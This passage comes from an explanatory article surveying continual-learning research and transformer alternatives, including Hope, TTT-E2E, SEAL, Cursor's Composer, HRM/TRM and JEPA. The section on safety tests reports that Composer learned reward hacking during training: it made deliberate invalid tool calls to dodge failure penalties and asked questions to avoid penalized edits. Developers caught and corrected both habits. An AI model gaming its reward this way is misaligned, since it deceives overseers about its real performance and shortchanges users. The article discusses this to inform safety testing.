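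These tests used Llama 3 models, which are transformers made by Meta, rather than Hope networks trained from scratch. The larger model had 8 billion weights. Behrouz and colleagues gave the feed-forward layers different update intervals and trained the models on another 15 billion tokens. They compared them with Llama models that had the same extra training but fixed feed-forward layers, so those models could learn the categories only from their context. They also tested elastic weight consolidation, which discourages changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, and a system that adds a separate learner to assist the language model. The modified models had the best accuracy on all three datasets.

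The comparison with the equally trained Llama is a good one, because it largely isolates the changing feed-forward layers. It supports the idea that some weights should change during use. But it supports a modified transformer, with its attention intact, and says nothing about replacing attention with self-modifying Titans. Sorting short texts into categories is also a long way from learning a new job. (The modified models also did better than context alone at learning two rare languages in turn.)

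The number of speeds seemed to matter too, since models with more levels of memory generally did better on questions about long patient records and research papers. Updating the slowest level about every 2,000 tokens worked nearly as well as updating it every 512, and took much less compute.

### Which parts of Hope help

Behrouz and colleagues removed or simplified Hope's components one at a time. The perplexities below are averages over two datasets, so they differ from those above.

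| Version | Perplexity | Reasoning accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full Hope | 12.24 | 58.1 |
| Without the continuum memory system | 13.04 | 57.3 |
| Without the extra clearing of old associations | 13.41 | 56.5 |
| Without momentum | 13.58 | 56.9 |
| Without forgetting (weight decay) | 13.71 | 57.2 |
| Keys from a fixed matrix | 13.77 | 56.9 |
| Values from a fixed matrix | 13.90 | 55.1 |
| Queries from a fixed matrix | 12.19 | 57.4 |

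Holding the matrix for keys or values fixed raised perplexity more than removing the whole continuum memory system. So for predicting ordinary text, self-modification seems to matter more than the slower speeds. This may not hold for continual learning, which the experiment didn't test.

Holding the query projection fixed slightly improved perplexity but lowered accuracy by 0.7 points. The perplexity gain doesn't fit well with the paper's conclusion that every component contributes. The paper also describes the queries inconsistently, since its formulas make the query projection the only one that doesn't adapt, but the full model in the experiment includes an adaptive one.

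More importantly, the table doesn't include a version in which the learning and forgetting rates come from fixed matrices, although critics of the transformer most often ask for control over those rates. Such a version was later tested in a network for images.

### When self-modification runs away

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VisionHOPE*, adapted the self-modifying half of Hope to images. The network scans each image in four directions, along the rows and columns and back, and updates five memories as it goes. The memories are plain matrices and vectors, so the update has a simple form:

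$$M_t=M_{t-1}\big(\alpha_t I-\eta_t k_tk_t^{T}-\eta_t(k_t-v_t)k_t^{T}\big)$$

Every step multiplies the old memory by the expression in brackets, and nothing in the formula keeps that expression small. Suppose each quantity is a single number, with a key of 1, a value of −3, a learning rate of 0.5 and a retention of 0.9. The memory is then multiplied by 0.9 − 0.5 − 2, which is −1.6. If these numbers stayed the same, the memory would be about 110 times its original size after ten steps. In the real network they change, because the growing memories also produce the next keys, values and rates, which can speed up the growth.

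Peng and colleagues limit the learning rate, mainly to $(1-\alpha_t)$ divided by the distance between key and value. In the example, this limit is 0.1 / 4 = 0.025, so the multiplier becomes 0.9 − 0.025 − 0.1 = 0.775 and the memory no longer grows. The rate approaches the limit smoothly instead of being cut off abruptly. Another limit, $2\alpha_t$ divided by the squared length of the key, prevents the network from overcorrecting what it has stored. Here it would be 1.8, far above 0.025, so it has no effect.

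Without the smooth limit, the calculations broke down early in training. An abrupt cut-off kept training stable, but accuracy on the ImageNet image classification test fell from 82.3% to 81.8%. Removing the further limit made no difference.

Peng and colleagues prove that, with both limits in place, no update can increase the overall size of a memory. That may be harmless when the network processes a single image, since the memories return to their trained starting values before the next one. The design looks less suitable for learning over months, because a memory that can never grow would tend to fade.

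Their experiments also supply a comparison missing from Hope's. Using fixed mappings to set the learning and forgetting rates lowered accuracy from 82.3% to 82.0%. Fixing the mappings for keys and values gave 81.9%, and fixing all four gave 81.7%. So letting the network adjust its own learning and forgetting rates while it works added only about 0.3 points in this case.

The largest version of VisionHOPE scored 85.6% on ImageNet, compared with 85.5% for the best rivals of similar size. In a simpler layout, VisionHOPE scored 83.4%, compared with 81.8% for DeiT, a standard vision transformer. These results show that self-modifying memories can work in practical networks with around 90 million weights, but they are not evidence of continual learning, because nothing carries over from one image to the next.

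Hope was also unstable when trained on text. Google has released no code or weights for it, so the pseudonymous developer smallhours19 rebuilt it in *HOPE* and had to add stabilizing techniques that Google's paper does not mention. The reproduction has only 30.6 million weights, reads raw bytes instead of tokens, and trains in about seven hours on one graphics processor. It could use information from 6,600 bytes earlier in a text, although it had trained on sequences of only 2,048 bytes. This makes it more credible that the mechanism works as described, but the published summary does not compare the reproduction with a transformer, so Hope's lead in perplexity still rests on Google's own experiments.

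### Forgetting a little less

Google says in its announcement that Nested Learning is meant to "mitigate or even completely avoid" catastrophic forgetting. Behrouz and colleagues are more careful in the paper, where they write that forgetting is not "solved" in general. They describe it as a natural consequence of compression, because a network with limited capacity must lose some old information to store new information.

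*Language Models Need Sleep*, the 2026 follow-up, goes further and says that Hope only postpones forgetting. The updates pass knowledge to slower blocks without adding capacity. They also favour whatever the model retrieves often, and they depend on the current context, so they do little to connect new knowledge with old.

As a remedy, Behrouz and colleagues propose regular periods of "sleep" in which the model receives little or no new input. The model first activates unused weights in a slower block and trains them to reproduce what the faster blocks have learned. It then generates its own practice material and trains on it by reinforcement learning. If such periods are necessary, continual learning requires more than updating at several speeds, and a network would also need spare weights and time to practice what it has learned.

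Bing Liu, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Chicago who wrote a textbook on continual learning, is less impressed by the approach. He told the publication Transformer that the idea wasn't new and that Nested Learning is "not a breakthrough", because the researchers are "probably just making the model forget a little bit less". People still have to prepare the training data and decide which parts of the model should update and when. He also warned that a model with several learning systems is hard to control, because it's difficult to tell which one caused a mistake.

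Liu is right about the timetable and the data. He expects a human-level learner to keep its old memories, collect its own data from new experiences, and work out what problem it is trying to solve. Hope's experiments test only whether it keeps old memories. But "a little bit less" may understate the results with Llama, where changing the feed-forward layers worked better than both context alone and an established method for reducing forgetting.

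Chris Paxton, a roboticist quoted in the same article, objected that Hope is tiny compared with the leading models and still seems far from usable beyond toy tasks. When an investor asked Behrouz how far the work had come towards continual learning, Behrouz said it might be enough, "but I doubt that".

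## The view that transformers only need to go on training

Hope's best results on continual learning came from Llama models that kept their attention layers while their feed-forward layers went on changing. This fits a middle position in the debate, which holds that developers can keep the transformer but should not stop training it at release. On this view, they need a way to keep applying ordinary gradient descent to new experience, with little compute and without ruining what the model has already learned, but the network doesn't have to compute its own learning rule.

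Some methods of this kind adapt the weights to a single text and then discard the changes. Others keep the changes, and so have to deal with forgetting.

### Training on a text while reading it

*End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) treats reading a long text as a small training run. Its method, TTT-E2E, uses a transformer whose attention layers cover only about the last 8,000 tokens, so the model can retain older information only in its weights.

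The model reads 1,000 tokens and predicts each one before seeing it. It then averages the gradients of those predictions, takes one step, and reads the next 1,000 tokens with the changed weights:

$$W_i=W_{i-1}-\eta\,\frac{1}{b}\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{batch }i}\nabla\ell_t(W_{i-1})$$

Here $\ell_t$ is the usual next-token loss and $b$ is the batch of 1,000 tokens. The model updates its weights 128 times over a text of 128,000 tokens. When it writes a long text of its own, it trains on that too.

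In each of the last quarter of the blocks, one feed-forward layer changes and a second stays fixed to protect what the model learned in pre-training. The rest of the model does not change. In a model with 24 blocks, updating one or three of them stored too little of a long text, while updating twelve worked about as well as updating six.

How much these updates help depends heavily on the starting weights. In a small test with all the attention removed, an ordinarily trained network gained little from the updates, but when an outer loop had prepared its starting weights, it predicted almost as well as a transformer with full attention.

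A model with a single weight shows why. Suppose half of all texts have the loss $w^2$ and the other half have $3(w-4)^2$. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss, which gives $w=3$. Now suppose the model takes one gradient step of size 1/6 on each text. On the second kind of text, the step lands exactly on 4 from any starting point. On the first kind, it covers only a third of the distance to zero, so a start at 3 ends at 2, with a loss of 4. An outer loop would therefore start the weight at 0, where the loss on the second kind of text is 48 before the update but the loss on both kinds is zero after it.

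TTT-E2E does the same with millions of weights. In training, it runs the updates on each text as if the model were already in use, adds up the losses along the way, and adjusts the starting weights to lower that total.

### The gist without the details

The largest models had 3 billion weights and trained on 164 billion tokens. TTT-E2E had a lower loss than a transformer with full attention, and its lead stayed about the same as the texts grew from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. Mamba 2 and Gated DeltaNet, which compress earlier text into a fixed-size memory, fell behind on longer texts. At 128,000 tokens, the transformer with a limited window had the highest loss of all the models, and adding the updates gave it the lowest.

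But most of the lead comes from early in a text. It appears even in the first 1,000 tokens, before any update, when both models do the same computation with different weights. Tandon and colleagues suggest this is because a fixed model has to be ready for everything that might follow, while theirs only has to handle the next batch. Near the end of a long text, the two models perform almost equally well. So the updates let the model keep up with full attention, but the results don't show that it makes better use of distant text.

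A smaller experiment supports the middle position more directly. With 760 million weights, full attention had a loss of 2.827. The slightly modified TTT-E2E network had a loss of 2.825 with its updates switched off and 2.805 with them on, so nearly all of the improvement came from continuing to train.

At 128,000 tokens, TTT-E2E read a text 2.7 times as fast as full attention, because its computation per token doesn't grow with the text's length. But training on texts of 8,000 tokens, the length used in pre-training, took 3.4 times as long as with full attention, because the outer loop needs gradients of gradients, which standard fast attention software doesn't support. At 128,000 tokens, training was 1.2 times as fast. Tandon and colleagues think developers could avoid most of the extra training time by starting from an already trained transformer, but they haven't tried it.

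The biggest weakness is exact recall. The table shows how often each model found a passkey hidden in a long text, next to the share of the text that fits in the 8,000-token window.

| Tokens in the text | Full attention (%) | TTT-E2E (%) | Share of text in the window (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 16,000 | 100 | 46 | 50 |
| 32,000 | 100 | 24 | 25 |
| 64,000 | 100 | 13 | 13 |
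| 128,000 | 99 | 6 | 6 |

The last two columns are almost the same. TTT-E2E seems to have found the passkey when it was still inside the window and hardly ever otherwise, so the weights had kept almost nothing of it. This makes sense, because a random number in an unrelated passage doesn't help predict the rest of the text. Such forgetting would be a serious problem for a model that has to remember an account number or a patient's dose.

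The changes also vanish, because the updated layers reset to their starting weights before each new text. A developer could leave out the reset, and Tandon and colleagues cite earlier work on a robot's video stream where this helped a lot. But their outer loop prepared the starting weights for one text at a time, so nobody knows how the model would behave after a thousand texts in a row.

### Making room for changes that last

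Low-rank adaptation makes lasting changes to a model by training relatively few weights. It keeps a trained matrix $W$ fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, so the layer computes $(W+BA)x$. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million weights, while $B$ and $A$ with a rank of 16 together hold 131,072. A company can keep a separate set of these added matrices, called an adapter, for each customer and remove it at any time.

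Leaving the original weights alone doesn't prevent forgetting, though. In *SCALE*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama model with about a billion weights on Korean web pages and tested it in English and Korean.

| Method | English average (%) | Korean average (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 47.1 | 51.2 |
| Training all the weights | 42.8 | 57.2 |
| Low-rank adapter | 42.6 | 57.3 |
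| Extra layers (LLaMA Pro) | 44.6 | 55.8 |
| Extra width (SCALE-Preserve) | 46.1 | 53.1 |
| Extra width (SCALE-Route) | 46.5 | 55.5 |

The adapter harmed the model's English as much as training all the weights did. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test with four choices per question, the model's score fell from 36.8% to 25.8%, about what guessing would give. Removing the adapter would restore the model's English but undo its training in Korean. An adapter also fits only the model it was trained on, so its owner has to train a new one when that model changes.

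The usual remedy is replay, which mixes old data with the new. Lee and colleagues left English out of their training text because even a little of it would have acted as replay. Real developers would include some, so the table probably overstates how much their models would lose. But replay protects only what the replayed data covers, and people who download an open model rarely have its original training data. Old data also contains outdated facts, which replay reinforces. If a country has elected a new president, replaying last year's news pulls the model back towards naming the previous one.

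SCALE adds capacity instead. It lengthens each token's vector $x$ with some extra numbers $z$ and adds new matrices $U$, $R$ and $T$ to match. Where the model used to compute $Wx$, it now computes two outputs:

$$y=Wx+Uz,\qquad y_{\text{extra}}=Rx+Tz$$

The first output replaces the old one. With $W=2$, $x=3$ and $z=4$, it stays at 6 as long as $U$ is zero. If training raises $U$ to 0.5, the output becomes 8, and the old computation has changed. SCALE-Preserve therefore holds $U$ at zero everywhere. It still lost about a point in English, presumably because the new part adds its own scores to the final prediction.

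SCALE-Route lets $U$ change in the upper layers. For each token, it favours the old computation if the old and adapted versions nearly match, and otherwise uses the adapted one. It produced about 70% of the Korean gain from full training, but only 15% of the English loss.

This is a better trade-off, but it mostly delays forgetting. In a test with invented biographies, SCALE-Route stayed at 100% on the old people for the first 4,000 steps of training on new ones, then fell to 36.9% by the end. Full training fell to about 15% within 200 steps. The model also has to grow. Adding Korean took 256 extra numbers per token on top of this Llama model's original 2,048, so eight additions of that size would double its width.

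### A model that writes its own lessons

In all these methods, people choose what the model trains on. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a method that gives the model part of that choice. The model reads a passage and writes a list of things that follow from it. SEAL trains an adapter on the list, and the updated model then answers questions about the passage without seeing it. Reinforcement learning rewards the lists that led to the best answers, so the model learns to write better training material.

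The table gives the share of questions that a model with 7 billion weights got right.

| Training material | After one passage (%) | After 200 passages together (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| The passage alone | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| The passage and the model's own untrained notes | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| The passage and notes by GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| SEAL | 47.0 | 43.8 |

Training on the passage itself barely helped. Predicting a sentence in its original wording apparently doesn't teach a model to answer questions about it, so the content of the training data matters a lot. SEAL also did slightly better with its own notes than with those of GPT-4.1, a much larger model. But 47% is a modest score, since Zweiger and colleagues chose passages the model could fully understand when they were in its context.

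In a second experiment, a smaller model chose its own learning rate, the number of training passes, and how to rotate or flip example puzzles. Its choices led to the right answer 72.5% of the time on eight new puzzles, compared with 20% before reinforcement learning. Zweiger and colleagues had picked puzzles that were solvable with the right settings, and settings chosen by people solved all of them. Even so, an ordinary transformer can exercise some of the control that AutoHebb builds into the network by writing text.

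*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a follow-up, points out that the model's control is limited to choosing the data and settings, which a fixed procedure then turns into weight changes. During training, SEAL also needs a ready-made set of questions for every passage, and real documents don't come with one. Each trial takes 30 to 45 seconds, so a round of 250 trials, with five lists for each of 50 passages, would take two to three hours if they were run one at a time. When SEAL learned one passage after another, its scores on the earlier ones gradually fell.

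### Keeping old facts and correcting them

Preventing forgetting is not enough, because a model sometimes should discard what it has learned. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight methods on Qwen3-8B and finds that none works well in every setting.

One method, self-distillation, trains the new version of a model to give answers closer to those of the previous version. When the model learned to use tools, then to answer questions about finance, and then about biology, only self-distillation left all three scores at or above where they had started.

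The next test used facts that had changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026. On facts that had not changed, self-distillation's score fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. The pull towards old answers conflicted with the new facts, and this conflict damaged the model's answers about the unchanged ones. Reinforcement learning on right and wrong answers avoided this trade-off between learning new facts and keeping old ones. But when the model had to predict share prices from company reports, where the feedback is mostly noise, reinforcement learning made it worse, while self-distillation improved its predictions for later years.

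The experiment also included a form of test-time training that resets after each input. It never did better than the original model on share prices, which is unsurprising because it carried nothing over from one year to the next.

These results come from one fairly small model with its reasoning mode off, so the ranking of the methods may not hold for larger models. Every method did poorly on the changed facts, and the best score was only 0.24, from a method that rewrites the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged. Still, the results are a problem for the view that transformers only need to go on training. Someone has to decide which facts to keep and which to replace, and critics of the transformer would say that the network itself should do this.

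### What companies had released by December 2026

At least one company, the code editor maker Cursor, keeps training its own model, Composer, on its users' work. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how. Cursor collects billions of tokens of interactions, turns the users' reactions into rewards, and adjusts all the model's weights. If the new version passes Cursor's tests, the company releases it. The cycle takes about five hours.

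Users kept 2.28% more of the model's edits than of the previous version's, and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. The gains are small, but they come from real work, and the changes last. Cursor says the later Composer 2.5 is built on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. This kind of training therefore doesn't seem to require a special network.

Composer still falls well short of a person learning a job. Everyone gets the same new weights, so the model doesn't learn one customer's habits, although Jackson and colleagues are exploring versions for particular organizations. Engineers designed the rewards and decide when to release the new weights. Jackson and colleagues don't report whether the model has forgotten anything outside coding.

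Other companies are working on narrower or more personal forms of learning. Baseten (2026), which sells services for running AI models, considers continual learning "essentially solved" for tasks with a fixed format, such as summarizing documents, but not for general models. Baseten has a commercial interest in this claim, but the distinction is reasonable. The founders of the start-up Engram want to put a team's knowledge directly into a model's weights, as they explain in Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't appear to have announced a general model whose weights keep learning from its users after release.

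Sholto Douglas's prediction that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026 therefore looks wrong, with less than four weeks of the year left. Most people would expect a solution to let a general model learn from its own experience and keep what it learned, without engineers preparing every update. Nobody has publicly shown that, though a laboratory may have made more progress in private. The prediction's wording is loose enough that one could argue the problem is mostly solved, if long contexts, notes and frequent new versions count. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* makes a version of this argument, comparing such substitutes to aeroplanes, which fly without flapping their wings.

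Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, was more cautious. According to the publication Transformer, he told people to expect a major change in the algorithms and said the solution was "three or four or five" big papers away. TTT-E2E and SEAL could be two of those papers, but combining them would not solve the problem of forgetting.

### Safety tests for a changing model

At Davos in January 2026, Yejin Choi warned that old safety tests may no longer hold for models that keep learning after release. Her reason is that such models mix training and testing, which machine learning students are taught is "almost a sin". Choi does not oppose these models, and had co-written the TTT-E2E paper a month earlier.

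Composer shows how this can happen. At first, its training discarded any attempt in which the model made an invalid call to a tool, such as a malformed request to read a file. The model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the penalty for failing. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues noticed and corrected both habits. Neither was very dangerous, but the same process could produce more dangerous ones in a model with more access to the outside world.

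Testing every version is possible when all users share one model. A new version every five hours would mean about 1,750 a year, so nearly all of the testing would have to be automatic. Testing would be much harder if each user's model learned separately. If a million users each had a model that updated once a day, there would be a million new versions daily, and a hostile user could keep training a private copy until it misbehaved.

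Weight updates are easier to test if they are reset after each text than if they last. A developer can test the starting weights and the update rule together on many texts, and the reset limits how much any one text can change the model. These tests are incomplete, but so are tests of an ordinary transformer, because its behaviour depends on its context. Lasting updates add the risk that small changes build up over months, or that one bad conversation affects all the later ones.

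*In-Cell Learning* (2026) describes "loss of certification" as the main drawback of learning after release, more important than computing time. Benchmark results, safety reviews and outside approvals all apply to one particular set of weights. The paper proposes updates that leave the released file unchanged, with a proof that training cannot push the weights outside a permitted set. That would make it easier to return to the approved version, but the old safety tests would still not be valid for the updated one, because a model that has learned something no longer behaves exactly as it did when tested.

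Similar problems affect safety training. The keynote talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025) notes that many techniques for evaluating and aligning models assume a single base model that doesn't change. Developers who keep training a model would have to check that later updates hadn't weakened its earlier safety training. A model can forget that training as easily as the Llama model forgot English when it learned Korean.

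## The view that something other than learning control is missing

Some critics would not be satisfied even by a transformer that kept learning after release and never forgot anything. They think current models lack a way to reason without writing out the steps, a grasp of the physical world, explicit rules, or experience of their own. Some of these complaints are about architecture, but others are about what training rewards or where the data comes from, which developers could change while keeping the transformer.

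### Reasoning without writing

A transformer passes every token through the same number of layers, however hard the problem is. To compute for longer, a model writes out intermediate steps and reads them back, which researchers call chain of thought. Wang, Li and colleagues call this "a crutch" in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025), because one wrong step can derail the rest and hard problems take a lot of text. Their alternative, HRM, revises its internal vectors many times and writes only the answer.

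Much of the evidence for such networks comes from the ARC-AGI puzzles that preceded the ARC-AGI-3 games. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, a grey column divides each input into two panels, and the output marks the cells that are filled in both. Every puzzle has its own rule, and the solver gets two attempts to produce an answer with every cell correct. ARC-AGI-1 dates from 2019. ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, is harder because its puzzles usually combine two or more rules.

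HRM has a fast module with state $z_L$ and a slow module with state $z_H$. The fast module updates at every step, and the slow one only after the fast one has taken several:

$$z_L \leftarrow f_L(z_L,\,z_H,\,x),\qquad z_H \leftarrow f_H(z_H,\,z_L)$$

Here $x$ is the puzzle. According to Wang and colleagues, ordinary recurrent networks tend to settle too early, so further steps change almost nothing. In HRM, each update of the slow module gives the fast module a new starting point, so its state starts changing again. An outer loop then feeds both modules' states back in, up to 16 times. Training computes a loss and updates the weights after every pass through this loop.

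HRM has only 27 million weights. Trained from scratch on about 1,000 puzzles, it scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, compared with 34.5% for o3-mini-high, an OpenAI reasoning model from early 2025. It also solved 55% of a set of very hard Sudokus after training on 1,000 examples, while an ordinary transformer of the same size solved none. The paper's abstract describes Sudoku performance with 1,000 examples as nearly perfect, but reaching that level took about 3.8 million examples.

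### The loop matters more than the hierarchy

Wang and colleagues attribute HRM's performance to its brain-like division into fast and slow modules. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* tested this by changing one part at a time. When ARC Prize replaced both modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size and kept everything else, the transformer scored within about five points of HRM without any tuning.

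The outer loop mattered much more. Going from one pass to two raised the score by 13 points, and eight passes doubled it. Most of this benefit seems to come from training. A model trained with up to 16 passes scored over 15 points higher than one trained with a single pass, even when both used only one pass at test time. On hidden puzzles, HRM scored 32% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on ARC-AGI-2.

Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, then dropped the hierarchy altogether. The Tiny Recursive Model, or TRM, has one two-layer network $f$, a current answer $y$ and a working state $z$. It revises the working state six times and then the answer once:

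$$z \leftarrow f(x,\,y,\,z)\ \text{ (six times)},\qquad y \leftarrow f(y,\,z)$$

TRM repeats this three times in each pass of the outer loop. With 7 million weights, it scored 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-2, better than HRM on both. The table shows how its Sudoku score changed when Jolicoeur-Martineau altered one thing at a time.

| Version | Hard Sudokus solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Full TRM, without attention | 87.4 |
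| Two separate networks | 82.4 |
| Four layers, fewer repetitions | 79.5 |
| With attention | 74.7 |
| Far fewer repetitions | 73.7 |
| Gradient through the last steps only, as in HRM | 56.5 |
| HRM | 55.0 |

Using a separate network for each role made the model worse, which is further evidence against the hierarchy. Using HRM's shortcut for computing gradients caused the biggest drop in performance. The shortcut is valid only if the states have settled when it is applied, and Jolicoeur-Martineau found that they usually haven't. So a change in training explains most of TRM's lead on Sudoku. Attention hurt performance on Sudoku's small grids but helped on ARC-AGI-1, where TRM scored 29.6% without it.

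*What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that such a model's computation doesn't shrink in proportion to its number of weights. TRM has only two layers, but it applies a layer 672 times to produce one answer (2 layers × 7 updates × 3 repetitions × 16 passes).

A more serious problem with the ARC results is that neither HRM nor TRM receives a puzzle's demonstrations as input when solving it. The network receives the test grid and a learned label for the puzzle, so it must already have been trained on that puzzle's demonstrations. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, 2025) reports that a trained TRM's score fell from 40% to zero when it was given the wrong labels. ARC Prize likewise found that HRM, which usually scores 41%, still scored 31% after training only on demonstrations from the test puzzles. Both systems therefore use test-time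 training, and they depend on weight changes as much as on internal reasoning.

Roye-Azar and colleagues also found that, at inference, their TRM reached most of its final accuracy in the first step of recursion, scoring 38.25% after that step and 40.5% at the end. Another 10.75 points came from running the model on 1,000 rotated, shifted and recoloured copies of each puzzle and choosing the answer by vote.

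The strongest reply is *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, in which Vakde trained a small, ordinary transformer from scratch. Like TRM, it had a learned label for each puzzle and was trained on the demonstrations of the test puzzles. It matched TRM on ARC-AGI-1 and scored 7% on ARC-AGI-2 after an hour and a half of training on one graphics card. On these puzzles, training on the demonstrations seems to matter much more than looping.

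Sudoku is better evidence for looping, since the ordinary transformer failed completely on it. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) concludes that HRM keeps refining a candidate solution while taking the puzzle's constraints into account. But *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (Ren and Liu, 2026) reports that HRM can fail on a puzzle with a single unknown cell, and attributes such failures to HRM sometimes leaving a solution after finding it.

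Repeating layers is a modest change to the architecture, because the repeated layers can be transformer layers, as they are in HRM. Researchers have also built language models this way, called looped models. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) notes that running the layers $N$ times multiplies training compute by $N$, so a fair comparison gives looped and ordinary models the same compute. *There Is No Free Loop* (2026) reports that in such comparisons, looped models trained from scratch predict text less well than ordinary ones but reason well. It also cites an estimate that repeating a block is worth about half as much as adding a new one.

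### The Dragon Hatchling

The company Pathway has moved further from the transformer. Its chief executive, Zuzanna Stamirowska, says in Lorica's interview *What Comes After Transformers?* (2026) that chain of thought is glued on top of an architecture poorly suited to learning from experience. Pathway's alternative, the Dragon Hatchling, uses a form of linear attention over very many artificial neurons, few of which are active at once.

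Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues (2026), in *BDH-CQ*, describe a version that avoids the main weakness of HRM and TRM. It reads a puzzle's demonstrations $D_1,\dots,D_K$ one by one and stores them in a memory $S$. It then revises a separate workspace $H$ several times before producing the answer:

$$S_t = U(S_{t-1},\,D_t),\qquad H_{r+1} = F(H_r,\,S_K)$$

All the weights stay fixed, and the model has never trained on the puzzle, so this is in-context learning followed by repeated internal computation. Raising the internal computation from low to high increased the score from 21% to 29.5%, which suggests that the repetition helps while the model is running, unlike in TRM.

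The 29.5% on ARC-AGI-1 is the model's best result, and it is notable mainly for its low cost. The paper's headline figure for BDH-CQ, which has 150 million weights, is $0.0007 per puzzle. Engdahl and colleagues calculate that this is about 11 times cheaper than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which scored 34.2% at a low reasoning setting. But the paper also reports a run with the same 29.5% score that cost about $0.0027 per puzzle, which would make BDH-CQ about three times cheaper.

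Engdahl and colleagues also made new puzzles to find where the model fails. After seeing demonstrations of how to sort two to four bars by height, the model could nearly always sort five. With seven bars it solved 8 of 24 puzzles, and with eight bars only one. When the demonstrations included an example with eight bars, it solved 13 of another 24 eight-bar puzzles, compared with none before that example was added. On a related benchmark with three test grids per task, it solved only one or two of the three in 52 of 160 tasks. Someone who had understood the rule would normally solve all three. The model seems to pick up procedures from context that work on cases similar to the demonstrations but become unreliable on less similar ones.

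It is hard to tell how much the new architecture contributes. Pathway keeps the exact update rules secret, and the cost comparison uses models from the public leaderboard instead of a transformer trained on the same puzzles. Models that reason in writing now score much higher on ARC-AGI, although they cost more.

### Predicting the state of the world

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and was Meta's chief AI scientist for years, thinks the main gap is in how language models learn about the physical world. He argues that they know it mostly through descriptions, whereas young children learn that unsupported objects fall by watching them fall. He left Meta in late 2025 and founded a company, AMI Labs, to build systems that learn how the world behaves.

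An obvious approach is to train a network to predict the next frames of a video, but most of the detail in a video is unpredictable. Suppose a leaf is moving in the wind, and one pixel is equally likely to be black (0) or white (1) in the next frame. The guess with the lowest average squared error is 0.5, a grey that never occurs, and its squared error is always 0.25. Much of the effort of training a network to predict pixels goes into such details.

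LeCun's joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, predicts a summary of the scene instead:

$$\mathcal{L}=\big\|\,P\big(E(x)\big)-\bar E(y)\,\big\|$$

An encoder $E$ turns the visible part of a video, $x$, into a list of numbers, and a second encoder, $\bar E$, does the same for the hidden part, $y$. A predictor $P$ then predicts the second list from the first. If the encoders leave out a leaf but keep the car passing behind it, the leaf doesn't add to the prediction error.

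This creates a new problem, because encoders that gave the same output for every input would make every prediction perfect. Designers have to prevent this collapse. One common method is to make $\bar E$ a slowly updated copy of $E$ and train only $E$ and $P$ on the error, so that training can't directly change the target to match the prediction.

JEPA's best-known robotics result is V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in June 2025. Its encoder learned from over a million hours of internet video. Meta then trained a predictor on less than 62 hours of robot arm recordings to predict how the arm's movements would change the scene. To act, the system compares many possible sequences of movements and picks the one whose predicted outcome is closest to a picture of the goal. It makes the first movement of that sequence and then plans again.

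In two laboratories where Meta had collected no training data, the robot arms picked up unfamiliar objects and put them down elsewhere in 65% to 80% of attempts. That is impressive after training on so little robot data, but people had to break each task into steps by supplying pictures of intermediate goals. Household robots would need to be far more reliable and set those goals themselves.

Despite its name, JEPA mostly changes the training objective. V-JEPA 2's encoder and predictor are both transformers, so even complete success would not show that AGI needs a different network. The strongest reply to LeCun's wider claim is that models trained largely on text can also learn how an unfamiliar environment works, as GPT-6 Astra did in the ARC-AGI-3 games. But those games have simple graphics and fixed rules, so doing well in them is weak evidence that a model could learn to fold laundry.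 Other robotics groups start with a model trained on text and images and teach it to output movements. A direct test would train both kinds of system on the same robot data and compare them in homes that neither had seen.

### Rules that can be written down

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for thirty years that neural networks need to be combined with symbols, meaning explicit facts and rules that a program can manipulate. In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, he writes that neither approach is enough on its own. The Dragon Hatchling's trouble with sorting illustrates this, since a sorting program a few lines long handles eight bars as reliably as four because its rules don't depend on the number of bars.

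In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger tested how much a system can do with symbols alone. Their 2026 system, AlexNot, has no neural network. It searches for a short program that turns each demonstration's input into its output, and favors programs that are both simple and accurate.

Suppose the demonstrations contain 300 output cells. A program could list every cell and make no mistakes, but it would be long and useless on a new grid. "Flip the grid from left to right" is a single instruction. Even if it got three cells wrong, the instruction and three corrections would be much shorter than the list, so it is more likely to be close to the real rule. AlexNot evolves such programs by keeping the better candidates, changing them slightly and testing them again. Hand-written pattern-matchers, based on concepts that nearly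 all people share, such as movement and counting, guide the search.

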